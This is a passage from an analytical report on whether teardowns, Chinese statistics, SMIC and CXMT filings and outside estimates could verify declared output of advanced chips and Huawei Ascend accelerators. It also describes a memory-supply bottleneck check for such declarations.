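| N+3 process in the Kirin 9030 | Memory in one phone packaged in early November 2025; start of production unknown | 11 December 2025 | TechInsights | Probably months from production |

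The table covers only advances that somebody eventually found. It would omit any SMIC process that never reached a product outsiders could buy, so these lags are probably shorter than the true average. All five confirmations also came from one company. Ahmad and Wagner's employer, the research firm SemiAnalysis, has since built its own laboratory, and their study of the Kirin 9030 was its first public report.

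### What a teardown can prove

A teardown can establish the process used to make the sampled chip and usually its manufacturer. Markings sometimes add a date. Ahmad and Wagner found a CXMT memory package from week 45 of 2025 in one of their phones, which shows that Huawei assembled that phone in November 2025 or later. The date doesn't show when SMIC made the processor underneath the memory.

The same study shows the risk of generalising from a few samples. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT memory in some of the top-version phones they bought and Samsung memory in others, so a laboratory that opened only one phone would have identified only one supplier. They also warn that their finest measurements come from a handful of cuts and are approximate.

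The finished chip doesn't reveal which machines made it either. When TechInsights found N+1, many people asked whether SMIC had used American tools. Abt, writing for TechInsights in *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*, answered that the analysis reveals structures, materials and dimensions but cannot identify the tools. Abt expected SMIC's capacity to be very limited because the process was difficult, but nobody had counted wafers. News reports such as Fortune (2024) revealed the role of American equipment in the Kirin 9000S about six months after the phone came out.

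The most serious gap in using teardowns to check a production declaration is that they don't reveal the number of production lines. Suppose SMIC declares one N+3 line but runs two with the same recipe. Chips from both would have the same dimensions and materials, so a laboratory could examine hundreds of them without noticing the second line. Teardowns are therefore nearly useless for detecting extra output from a declared process, though they are good at exposing a process that a state has denied having.

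Identifying a chip's manufacturer may also become harder. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong's contract-chipmaking group at the government's direction. If Hua Hong changes the processes little, a chip from its fab could show the features of SMIC's process. Analysts might still find differences in layout or markings, but they would need a known sample from each fab for comparison.

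### Chips that go only to data centres

Anyone could buy a Mate 60 Pro in a shop in a Chinese city, but the 910B had no official documentation and went mostly to large cloud and technology companies. Its TSMC die stayed hidden for at least most of a year. Limited access was probably not the only reason, since almost everyone believed that SMIC made the chip and laboratories therefore had less reason to check. TechInsights eventually bought a card, so selling only to data centres slows discovery but does not prevent it.

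Future accelerators could be harder to obtain. American Affairs' *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* reports that in May 2024 the Chinese Semiconductor Industry Association warned insiders not to disclose technical information to the media and outside consultants. It also describes how China's supercomputing sector stopped announcing new machines after US export controls hit it in 2015. China has also blacklisted TechInsights, as a later section describes. Laboratories can buy some equipment that cloud companies resell, but they could not buy cards from a state data centre that kept all its working cards and destroyed the broken ones.

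So far, phones have given some warning of the processes used in AI chips. TechInsights confirmed N+3 in a phone about a year before the Ascend 950DT, which uses the same process, was due. But Huawei does not have to launch phones first. Under an agreement that counted AI chips, a state could hide a new process by reserving it for its own accelerators. In the earlier worked example, 1,000 wafers yielded about 20,000 working accelerators of the 950's size. A line that started 1,000 wafers a month and stayed hidden for a year, as N+1 did, could produce about 240,000 if memory and packaging kept pace.

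### What governments may have known

These lags end at the first public confirmation. An intelligence service may have known sooner, but the public record neither confirms nor rules this out. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2023), which used information up to 18 January 2023, described China as focusing on lower-capability, commodity chips because of export controls. Its China chapter did not mention 7-nanometre chips. But TechInsights had published the N+1 find six months before that cutoff, so the omission is only weak evidence that the agencies did not know.

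After the phone appeared, officials publicly asked for information and Congress relied on newspapers. In a letter of 14 September, the chairs of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) and other panels cited Computerworld and the Wall Street Journal as sources on the chip and asked for a briefing. In early October, Raimondo called the reports of the chip "incredibly disturbing" at a Senate hearing, according to Fortune (2023). Two of the chairs, McCaul and Gallagher (2023), then asked for a classified briefing on what intelligence had changed her mind. Such intelligence may not have existed, since Raimondo could have found the chip disturbing and still had no evidence that the factory was making it in quantity.

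In their public assessment of February 2024, excerpted on a university web page as USF's *US Threat Assessment* (2024), the intelligence agencies judged that China was making progress on 7-nanometre chips for cryptocurrency mining and phones but would struggle to make cutting-edge chips in high volume and quality. TechInsights had already found SMIC's processes in both kinds of product. Nothing in the published passage required a secret source, though the agencies may have known more.

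The US government had information that no teardown could supply. South China Morning Post's *US targets China’s top chipmaking plant after Huawei Mate 60 Pro* reported that in late 2023 the Commerce Department sent dozens of letters to American suppliers suspending their permission to sell to SMIC's most advanced plant. To send them, the department had to know which plant was the most advanced and who supplied it. Some of this could have come from export paperwork, since one supplier, Entegris, said it had been shipping under a valid licence.

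## What official statistics, company reports and outside estimates say about output

If China declared its advanced chip output, other governments would first compare the declaration with existing figures. China's statistics bureau publishes a monthly count of integrated circuits, and SMIC reports to shareholders every quarter. Analysts and American officials have published their own estimates of advanced wafers and finished Ascend chips.

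### The national count of integrated circuits

Chinese factories made 484.3 billion integrated circuits in 2025, 10.9 per cent more than the year before, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Industrial Production Operation in December 2025*. Growth has since accelerated. The bureau's *Industrial Production Operation in June 2026* gives 51.7 billion for June and 279.8 billion for the first half of the year. The total had reached 497.6 billion by the end of October, already more than in all of 2025, according to industry ministry figures in the business news report *前10月规上电子信息制造业营收同比增长21.4%* (第一财经, 2026). October's output was 21.9 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to the state television report *10月份工业经济总体平稳 发展质量持续提升* (央视新闻, 2026). That implies about 51 billion chips for the month, if the bureau has not revised its October 2025 figure.

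China's National Bureau of Statistics surveys every industrial firm with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, or about $2.9 million. Firms report every month except January. SMIC and CXMT are far above the threshold, but a new fab that has sold few chips might fall below it. The official output count could therefore miss a pilot line like the one PengXinWei runs for Huawei.

The survey counts pieces, whatever their size, process or price. The notes to the monthly releases don't specify whether a piece is a bare die or a packaged device. A 12-inch wafer holds about 70,000 power chips of one square millimetre each, so roughly 14,000 wafers of them would add a billion pieces to the national count. At the yield assumed in the earlier worked example, a thousand accelerators of the Ascend 950's size would need about 40 wafers and add a thousand pieces. The billion power chips would sell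 for $20 million at two cents each, the same as the thousand accelerators at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT.

The bureau also rounds the national figure to the nearest 100 million pieces. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 is only 1.5 per cent of that amount, so the published total would probably be the same if Huawei made ten times as many or none.

Provincial figures are less heavily rounded. CEIC's *China Industrial Production*, a commercial database, lists 778.744 million pieces for March 2025 in Anhui, where CXMT has its large Hefei plant, down from 949.857 million in the previous reading, for December 2024. An extra 100,000 accelerators would change a figure given to the nearest thousand, but nobody could detect them when consecutive readings differ by 171 million.

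The bureau's figures are not always consistent. Its *Industrial Production Operation in October 2025* gives 386.6 billion pieces for the first ten months, and its *Industrial Production Operation in November 2025* gives 43.9 billion for November. Adding December's 48.1 billion brings the total to 478.6 billion, 5.7 billion less than the published annual figure. The mismatch is larger in 2026, when output for January to October was 28.7 per cent above the figure published a year earlier but the official growth rate was 23 per cent.

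The bureau's notes offer an innocent explanation for the growth rate. Firms enter and leave the survey each year, so the bureau recalculates the previous year's output for a comparable set of firms. It also removes output that company groups have counted twice in different regions. The official growth rate implies that the comparable figure for January to October 2025 was about 404.6 billion, not 386.6 billion.

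The figures for early 2026 are harder to explain. The bureau's *Industrial Production Operation from January to February 2026* shows growth of 12.4 per cent, and its *Industrial Production Operation in April 2026* shows growth of 24.7 per cent for the first four months and 22.1 per cent for April alone. All three rates can be right only if March output rose by about 58 per cent. More likely, the bureau revised the January and February figures after publishing them. None of this is evidence of fraud, but the 5.7 billion pieces missing from the 2025 monthly figures are about 3,800 times Epoch AI's estimate of Ascend output for 2026.

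Chinese officials have falsified industrial statistics in other fields. In January 2018 the government of Inner Mongolia cut 290 billion yuan, about 40 per cent of the region's industrial total, from the 2016 value added of its larger industrial firms. The bureau surveys the same category of firms for integrated circuits, though this case did not concern chip counts.

Trade data offer little help in checking the output count. Yuan, in *MIIT*, reported output of 221.4 billion circuits and exports of 175.6 billion for January to August, apparently of 2023. The difference between them is not the number that stayed in China, because exports can include chips made elsewhere. The value of exports has grown much faster than output. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that exports rose 111.1 per cent to $341.07 billion in the first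 ten months of 2026, and *中国10月集成电路出口395.94亿美元 同比增长137.1%* (每日经济新闻, 2026) gives a rise of 137.1 per cent for October alone. Higher prices, costlier products or a larger exported share could each explain why export value grew faster. Export data also exclude the accelerators that Huawei sells within China.

### What SMIC tells its shareholders

SMIC's reports are a better baseline, because they cover one company and include wafer counts. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.19 billion, a third more than a year earlier. *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026) reported that the company sold 21 per cent more wafers than in the same quarter of 2025. Monthly capacity, measured in 8-inch equivalents, rose from 844,250 wafers in the third quarter of 2024, according to the South China Morning Post, to 1.117 million two years later. That increase equals about 121,000 12-inch wafers a month, so a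 large rise in advanced production could be hidden within it.

SMIC once divided its revenue by process too, but it dropped that breakdown around 2022. Analysts at a Chinese broker, 付 and 王 (2026), in *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*, list the breakdowns that remain:

| Breakdown of wafer revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Shares |
|---|---|
| End use | Consumer electronics 40.6%, industrial and automotive 19.3%, computers and tablets 18.3%, smartphones 14.3%, connected devices and wearables 7.5% |
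| Wafer size | 12-inch 78.9%, 8-inch 21.1% |
| Customer region | China 90.8%, United States 7.8%, Europe and the rest of Asia 1.4% |

SMIC does not list data centres or AI among its end uses, so it is unclear where it records the wafers for Ascend processors. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed part of the quarter's growth to AI. But according to Ma, the products Zhao named were power-related chips, specialty memory and controllers, which support AI processors and do not require a 7-nanometre-class process.

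Revenue sets a rough upper limit on advanced output. 凤凰网 calculated an average of about $1,008 per 8-inch-equivalent wafer, which puts wafer revenue for the quarter at about $3.06 billion. SMIC does not publish a price for its advanced wafers. At an illustrative price of $10,000 per 12-inch wafer, sales of 20,000 a month would bring in $600 million a quarter, or 20 per cent of wafer revenue, and sales of 45,000 a month would bring in $1.35 billion, or 44 per cent.

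Both amounts fit within SMIC's revenue from 12-inch wafers. The larger one exceeds the roughly $1 billion in combined revenue from phones, computers and tablets, so SMIC would have to be recording some advanced wafers under another use. This is weak evidence against the higher volume, because the price is a guess and Ascend chips don't clearly belong in any of SMIC's revenue categories. If every 12-inch wafer SMIC sold were advanced, its revenue would allow about 80,000 a month at the same price, or about 160,000 at $5,000 a wafer. A verifier could use the accounts to detect an absurdly high declaration from SMIC, but not to set a minimum for its advanced output.

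SMIC's results also cover only its own business, so they would not include output from the fabs Huawei has been equipping for itself. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to the SemiAnalysis study *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). The study cites reporting that Huawei's fabs could together produce more than SMIC in 2026.

### How many advanced wafers

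The same SemiAnalysis study forecasts SMIC's advanced capacity and Huawei's chip output. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had earlier reported a SMIC capacity target. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave Congress the US government's estimate of Ascend production.

| Source and date | Figure | What it measures | Basis |
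|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025 | 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 | SMIC's target for 7-nanometre capacity | Industry sources |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below | SemiAnalysis's own forecast |
| Nikkei Asia, early 2026 | Fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably a month | Advanced output of all Chinese firms | Two unnamed people |
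| Kessler, June 2025 | 200,000 Ascends or fewer in 2025 | Huawei's production | US government assessment, method unpublished |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 Ascends in 2025 | Chips shipped, with dies from TSMC or SMIC | Estimates of die and memory supply |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 Ascends in 2025, 1.5 million in 2026 | Chips produced, whatever the origin of their parts | For 2026, the memory available for each model |

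The CSIS figure is a goal, so it doesn't conflict with a lower figure for what SMIC achieved. It is harder to reconcile the 45,000 wafers in the SemiAnalysis forecast with the fewer than 20,000 that Nikkei Asia's sources gave a few months later. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since SemiAnalysis estimated what SMIC's machines could process at the end of the year, while Nikkei Asia's sources described output. Output lags behind capacity while a company is expanding, and a capacity figure based on N+2 would be too high for any line that SMIC had moved to the slower N+3.

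Other differences in definition make the gap harder to explain. Nikkei Asia's figure covers the whole country and includes 10-nanometre chips, while the SemiAnalysis figure covers only SMIC's chips at 7 nanometres and below. The national figure should therefore be larger.

SMIC's utilisation rate can be used to test whether idle machines could account for the gap. In the second quarter of 2026 the company used 93.7 per cent of its capacity, leaving the equivalent of about 31,000 12-inch wafers a month unused. If nearly all of that unused capacity was on the advanced lines, SMIC could have had capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month and made fewer than 20,000. In the third quarter utilisation rose to 97.3 per cent, and unused capacity fell to about 13,000 wafers a month. With capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers, SMIC would then have had to make at least 32,000 a month. That minimum assumes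 that no other line ran above its rated capacity and that SMIC included all its advanced lines in its total capacity.

Idle machines could therefore explain the gap when Nikkei Asia published its figure, but not by the autumn. Yield cannot explain it at any date, because a wafer counts as one wafer however many of its dies work. Unless Nikkei Asia's sources were leaving out scrapped or trial wafers, at least some of the gap is a disagreement about how much SMIC can make. One of the sources called the "quality and quantity of the output" the main bottleneck, which suggests that production was below the machines' nominal capacity.

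SMIC's reports also help in judging the national goal of 100,000 advanced wafers. The company added about 8,000 12-inch wafers of monthly capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to AnySilicon, a chip industry website, and about 9,000 in the third. At that pace it would need more than two years to add 80,000, even if all the new capacity were for advanced chips. To reach the goal sooner, China would have to convert older lines or rely on Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked fabs. One of Nikkei Asia's sources described a larger target of another 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030.

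### How many Ascends

Yield matters much more when analysts convert wafers into accelerators. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough logic dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs, which need two dies each, and almost half a million 910Bs, which need one. That is about 2.5 million dies. At the 18 per cent yield in the earlier worked example, SMIC would need about 15,000 wafers a month, most of the national total given by Nikkei Asia's sources. At 39 per cent, the yield implied by the lower defect density that SemiAnalysis heard of in 2023, it would need fewer than 7,000.

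A mistake in units can distort an output estimate more than a wrong yield assumption. Patel and colleagues write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". A wafer holds only about 80 candidate dies of the 910C's size, so 20,000 wafers would supply at most 1.6 million, even if every die worked. The claim makes sense if they meant millions per year.

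Kessler's figure of 200,000 chips and SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000 are for the same year, and Patel and colleagues dismiss a reported estimate of 200,000 as "significantly off the mark". The figures may differ because the US government counted only chips with Chinese-made logic dies. The SemiAnalysis total includes chips with dies from TSMC, and SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC had supplied Huawei with more than 2.9 million of those dies.

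Those TSMC dies could have been enough for every Ascend SemiAnalysis counted in 2024 and 2025. It put shipments at 507,000 in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and at 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 other Ascends, presumably also 910Bs, in 2025. These chips contain at most about 2.2 million dies. If one package in five failed, Huawei would have used about 2.8 million. Patel and colleagues do not believe SMIC contributed nothing, but their shipment figures are compatible with any SMIC contribution from zero upwards, so the figures cannot be used to test a declaration of dies made in China.

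Different definitions of an Ascend explain only part of the disagreement. If SMIC made 2.5 million dies in 2025, it made several times the number needed for 200,000 Ascends. A memory shortage may have kept Huawei from finishing most of them. In that case, Kessler could be right about finished Chinese-made chips and SemiAnalysis about dies. A declaration that reported dies, packages and stocks separately would show whether this happened.

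Two forecasts for 2026 nearly agree on the number of accelerators that Chinese HBM could support. Patel and colleagues expected Chinese memory to limit Huawei to between 250,000 and 300,000 910Cs if it could not smuggle in more memory. Epoch AI's total is much higher, at 1.5 million chips, but only 240,000 of them use Chinese HBM.

Estimates that agree don't always confirm each other, because they may share a source. Epoch AI notes that its 2026 total matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. But half of Epoch AI's total, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a Tom's Hardware report of Huawei's plans. If Huawei had exaggerated its plans to the press, both numbers would be too high. The SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI figures for 2025 are also close, but this proves little if both rely on the same evidence about stockpiled parts.

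### How large an error these figures would expose

The national count could not expose any plausible lie about AI chips, and SMIC's accounts could expose only a gross overstatement.

The outside estimates are more useful but vary widely. Suppose SMIC made 45,000 advanced wafers a month and China declared 20,000. China would be declaring less than half of actual output, but could cite Nikkei Asia's sources to defend its figure. Over a year, it would leave out 300,000 wafers. At the yields in the earlier example, that is enough for about 6 million working accelerators the size of the 950, four times Epoch AI's estimate of all the Ascends made in 2026.

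A declaration of finished chips for 2025 could be wrong by a factor of four and still agree with a published estimate. If Huawei made 805,000 Ascend chips, a declared figure of 200,000 would match the US government's number. An even lower figure would not contradict Kessler, who gave only an upper limit. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 also has a wide margin. Its central figures put Huawei's computing output at just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, but the extremes of its confidence intervals allow 6 per cent.

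Public data alone could expose a false declaration of logic output only if the declaration was wrong by more than a factor of two in wafers or four in finished chips. Governments may hold better figures than they publish. Memory supply limits hidden output more tightly. To turn 300,000 hidden wafers into 6 million accelerators like the 950DT, Huawei would need tens of millions of HBM stacks, far more than any estimate of Chinese production allows.

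## Using CXMT's high-bandwidth memory output to check declared AI chips

If every chip of a given model needs a known number of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks, the supply of stacks sets a ceiling on how many chips anyone could have finished. A bottleneck check compares a declared chip figure with that ceiling. HBM is the obvious part to count in China because Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues consider it the scarcest component of Huawei's accelerators. Patel and colleagues note that in trade talks Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography tools.

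### The bottleneck inequality

For one chip model over a given period, the ceiling is:

N ≤ p × (M + S + X) ÷ k

N is the number of finished chips, k is the number of stacks in each, and p is the share of chips that survive packaging. On the supply side, M is the number of working stacks from domestic plants, S is the number drawn from stock, and X is the number imported illicitly. The Ascend 950DT has four stacks, so at the 80 per cent packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes for the 910C, 240,000 finished 950DTs would need 1.2 million stacks.

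A state hiding chips would declare too few, so its figure would stay below the ceiling. Inspectors can still subtract that figure from the ceiling to find the most chips the state could be hiding. Suppose they confirm a supply of 1.2 million stacks and the state declares 200,000 950DTs. Up to 40,000 more could exist, unless inspectors find the remaining 200,000 stacks in a warehouse. If the state instead declared 350,000, it would need at least 200,000 stacks from an unknown source, even if no package had failed.

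Huawei also shares the domestic supply with other designers, including Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba. Inspectors would have to add up every designer's chips or know how many memory stacks each designer received.

### Making HBM

HBM starts as ordinary dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of computers and phones. The main steps are:

1. A fab makes memory dies on 12-inch wafers. Etching machines cut deep, narrow holes into the silicon, and other machines line them and fill them with copper. These through-silicon vias will carry signals and power between the layers.
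2. A tester probes each die and marks the bad ones.
3. Machines glue the wafer to a carrier, grind it down to about 50 micrometres and cut it into dies.
4. A bonding machine stacks the good dies, usually eight or twelve, on a base die that connects the stack to the processor. Tiny solder bumps join the layers.
5. Another tester checks the finished stack.

*China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, a SemiAnalysis study by Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), models the losses for CXMT's eight-layer HBM3. In the model, about 35 per cent of the dies pass the wafer test and about 70 per cent of the stacks survive the later steps, for an overall yield of about 25 per cent. The wafer-test yield is low partly because an HBM die is larger than an ordinary memory die and has to meet stricter requirements. During stacking, thin dies can crack or warp, and bonds can fail.

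A stacking yield for eight-layer stacks cannot be applied to twelve-layer ones, because each added layer is another chance of failure. If every layer had the same independent chance of success, a 70 per cent yield for eight layers would imply about 95.6 per cent per layer, and twelve layers at that rate would yield only 59 per cent. Real failures are not independent, so this calculation only illustrates the effect.

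### What CXMT and XMC had achieved by December 2026

When CXMT delivered its HBM3 samples to Huawei in 2025, DIGITIMES reported that mass production would follow in 2026 and that HBM3E development would finish in 2027. Later reports said HBM3 mass production would be delayed, but disagreed about how long. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* put the delay at a few months, to the second half of 2026, while Tsai, in *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026*, cited Korean media reports of a longer one. In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to produce eight-layer HBM3 reliably, and saw a growing chance that it would skip HBM3 for HBM3E.

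CXMT's HBM3E arrived earlier than planned, but only in the small quantities that The Information reported. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called the output risk production and gave 2027 as a possible date for mass production. The most detailed account is Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), from late October. Its two unnamed sources said CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers, and one expected limited production to begin within two months. They put CXMT's yield at 20 to 30 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. One said the memory performed in tests more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E.

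These accounts, like Downing's report, cast doubt on Epoch AI's estimate that domestic HBM could supply 240,000 950DTs in 2026. Stacks from wafers that entered production in November would not be in finished accelerators until about April 2027. The estimate is probably too high unless CXMT made much more HBM3 earlier in the year than anyone has reported.

CXMT's own filings contain very little about HBM. Its draft listing prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), lists three uses for the money from its share sale: upgrading its production lines, upgrading its DRAM technology, and researching future memory. The glossary defines the standard memory types for computers (DDR), phones (LPDDR) and graphics cards (GDDR), but not HBM. Wang and colleagues found no mention of HBM in the prospectus. The Korean news outlet Edaily nevertheless reported that part of the money would go towards mass production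 of HBM3.

The omission of HBM from CXMT's prospectus is poor evidence that the company had no HBM programme, since DIGITIMES had reported the samples for Huawei two months before the filing. The prospectus also left out LPDDR6, a new type of phone memory, which appeared in CXMT's interim report eight months later.

The accounts are more useful, because they put a rough ceiling on HBM sales. According to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026), CXMT had revenue of 150.3 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. LPDDR provided 65.86 per cent, DDR 31.60 per cent, and other products and services 1.68 per cent, or about $365 million. At Epoch AI's price of $15 per gigabyte for smuggled HBM, a 24-gigabyte stack would be worth $360. If all the income from other products and services had come from HBM at that price, CXMT would have sold about a million stacks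 in six months, enough for 200,000 950DTs.

The true number is probably far lower, because the same category must cover other products and CXMT's HBM is likely to cost more than $15 per gigabyte. The ceiling could also be about 50 per cent higher, because the published shares leave 0.86 per cent of revenue unexplained. The ceiling would not apply if CXMT recorded HBM sales under DDR.

Much less is known about XMC, a Wuhan chipmaker owned by the flash-memory producer YMTC. Epoch AI assumes XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. On those assumptions, XMC's memory would go into about 28,000 of the 240,000 chips, but the one-tenth ratio is a modelling choice.

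### How many wafers CXMT uses for HBM

Several outlets reported that CXMT would devote 60,000 wafers a month to HBM3 in 2026, a fifth of its capacity. Digital Today attributed the figure to foreign media, including Tom's Hardware, and Wccftech attributed it to the Korean outlet MK, so the reports may all come from one source. Wang and colleagues estimate about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and nearly 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's model uses these lower figures.

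The example below converts wafers into stacks and chips. It assumes a 110-square-millimetre die, a typical size for HBM. The formula used earlier for logic dies gives about 579 dies per 12-inch wafer. At a 35 per cent die yield, about 203 work, enough for 25 stacks of eight dies. About 18 of those survive stacking.

| HBM wafers a month | Basis | Working stacks a month | 950DTs a month, after packaging losses |
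|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | SemiAnalysis estimate for the end of 2025 | 89,000 | 18,000 |
| 30,000 | SemiAnalysis estimate for the end of 2026 | 530,000 | 106,000 |
| 60,000 | Reported plan for 2026 | 1.06 million | 213,000 |

At 30,000 wafers a month for a full year, CXMT could supply nearly 1.3 million 950DTs. Epoch AI's estimate is far lower because CXMT would reach that rate only in December and chips take five months to finish. Epoch AI says these two adjustments cut its 2026 estimate by a factor of four, leaving about 90,000 wafers' worth of memory. Huawei would receive 75 per cent of the resulting stacks, plus XMC's. In the worked example, this comes to about 270,000 chips, close enough to 240,000 to suggest the assumed die size is reasonable.

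The lower wafer estimates are more convincing than the reported plan. Wang and colleagues checked theirs against CXMT's filings, in which DDR and LPDDR made up about 99 per cent of revenue in 2025. *审计报告* (2026), the audit report for the listing, also names these two as CXMT's main products, with combined sales of 60.2 billion yuan that year. CXMT also has a commercial reason to limit HBM, because a wafer of ordinary DRAM provides more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM on a like-for-like basis, and earns a higher margin during the current shortage. Wang and colleagues' forecast already assumes that the government will push CXMT to make more HBM than its profits justify, so if they have misjudged that pressure, their wafer count will be wrong too.

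Even an exact wafer count would leave the yield uncertain. At 30,000 wafers a month, an overall yield of 30 per cent rather than 20 per cent would add about 217,000 stacks, enough for about 43,000 finished 950DTs. Both yields are within the range that Reuters' sources gave.

### The memory in Huawei's 2026 chips

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 combines four sources of memory:

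| Model | Chips | Source of memory | HBM stacks needed, with packaging losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT | None |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 4.3 million |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 1.2 million |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 400,000 |

Inspectors who knew CXMT and XMC's exact HBM output could use it to check only the 240,000 chips in the third row, 16 per cent of the total. The 910Cs and the other 950DTs depend on foreign HBM, so their number could rise or fall without any change in that output.

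The foreign stockpile is the largest of these unknowns. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in the month between 2 December 2024, when the United States announced its HBM controls, and the deadline for full compliance.

Epoch AI starts from these 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes and assumes that 80 per cent went to Huawei, which gives 166 million gigabytes. It then subtracts about 122 million gigabytes, including packaging losses, for the chips made in late 2024 and 2025: about 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each. The remaining 45 million or so would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because some of the 2025 chips used smuggled memory, which left more of the stockpile for 2026.

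This remainder is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. It is 280,000 chips if Huawei received 80 per cent of the stockpile, 410,000 if it received 90 per cent, and 150,000 if it received 70 per cent. An error of ten percentage points in that share therefore changes the result by 130,000 chips, more than half the number that domestic HBM is supposed to support.

The total size of the stockpile should be easier to establish than Huawei's share of it. Most of the stacks were exported openly before the controls took effect, so Samsung's sales records and South Korean customs data could confirm how many left South Korea. Those records could not show which Chinese company held the stacks afterwards or how many it had used.

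The smuggling estimate is weaker still, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. Epoch AI takes the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors that allegedly sell restricted HBM to China, and counts anything above a normal baseline as smuggling. It converts that money into memory at $15 per gigabyte and again assumes that Huawei gets 80 per cent. Reuters' sources said that HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. At three times the assumed price, the same revenue would buy memory for about 27,000 950DTs instead of 80,000.

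The method would also miss memory that reached China by other routes. Wang and colleagues describe re-exports through foreign offices and partner companies in third countries. Some firms ship partly assembled modules that are still legal to export to China, where someone removes the HBM and repackages it with a Chinese processor. Customs records would list these shipments as modules rather than memory stacks.

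### When the check becomes stronger

The check should cover more of Huawei's output after the foreign stockpile runs out, which Epoch AI expects to happen in 2026. S would then be close to zero, so the ceiling would depend only on domestic production and smuggling. Inspectors would still need evidence that the stockpile was gone, since a few million stacks would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

They could narrow the ceiling further by applying the inequality separately to each type of memory. The stockpile was mostly 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM2E, an older generation. The smaller version of the 950DT needs 24-gigabyte stacks of HBM3 or better, so a secret store of HBM2E could be used to make extra 910Cs but not extra 950DTs.

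Wang and colleagues forecast that CXMT's HBM production will grow to 55,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A larger share of Huawei's chips would then contain memory that inspectors could trace to a declared plant, but the same percentage error would hide more chips. A five per cent error on 100,000 wafers a month is 5,000 wafers, as many as CXMT was using for all its HBM at the end of 2025. At the yields in the worked example, that would support about 213,000 950DTs a year.

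### When the check becomes weaker

The check already misses half of Epoch AI's 2026 total because that half is made up of 950PR chips, which probably don't use HBM. In a purported image of the 950PR, the memory sits too far from the compute dies to be HBM. The chip's memory bandwidth, 1.6 terabytes a second, is also less than half that of the 950DT. Epoch AI thinks the memory resembles LPDDR and may come from CXMT.

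Counting CXMT's LPDDR would not be a useful substitute. At 128 gigabytes each, 750,000 of Huawei's 950PR chips a year would need 96 million gigabytes. In the worked example, a CXMT wafer used for HBM yields about 425 gigabytes, so a wafer of ordinary DRAM should yield at least 1,300. The 950PRs would therefore need about 6,000 wafers a month, or 2 per cent of CXMT's capacity. Even if Huawei doubled its output of 950PRs, the extra memory would be tiny compared with CXMT's sales to phone makers.

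Slower memory makes a chip less useful. The 950PR is best suited to processing prompts, which needs less bandwidth than generating answers. Patel and colleagues consider such memory unsuitable for leading language models that use modern reinforcement learning. But the 950PR has the same compute dies as the 950DT, so an agreement limiting computing capacity would still have to count it. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's roadmap that later chips will use slower memory, although a severe HBM shortage could change that.

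A designer can also change k, the number of HBM stacks per chip. If Huawei made an accelerator with two stacks instead of four, the same memory would support twice as many chips. Inspectors would need to open samples of each model and each new version to count the stacks. Wang and colleagues also expect Huawei and CXMT to use custom HBM that departs from the industry standard, which a declaration form could omit if it named only the standard types.

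More suppliers would make the domestic total harder to confirm. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* cites Citrini Research's analysis that the government is pushing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with XMC, JHICC and Swaysure. Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output* reports that YMTC, XMC's parent, is moving into HBM too. Epoch AI expects XMC, JHICC and Swaysure all to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030. An inspector could learn most of what there was to know about Chinese HBM at CXMT in 2026, but might have to check four or five companies by 2030.

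### Moving ordinary DRAM lines to HBM

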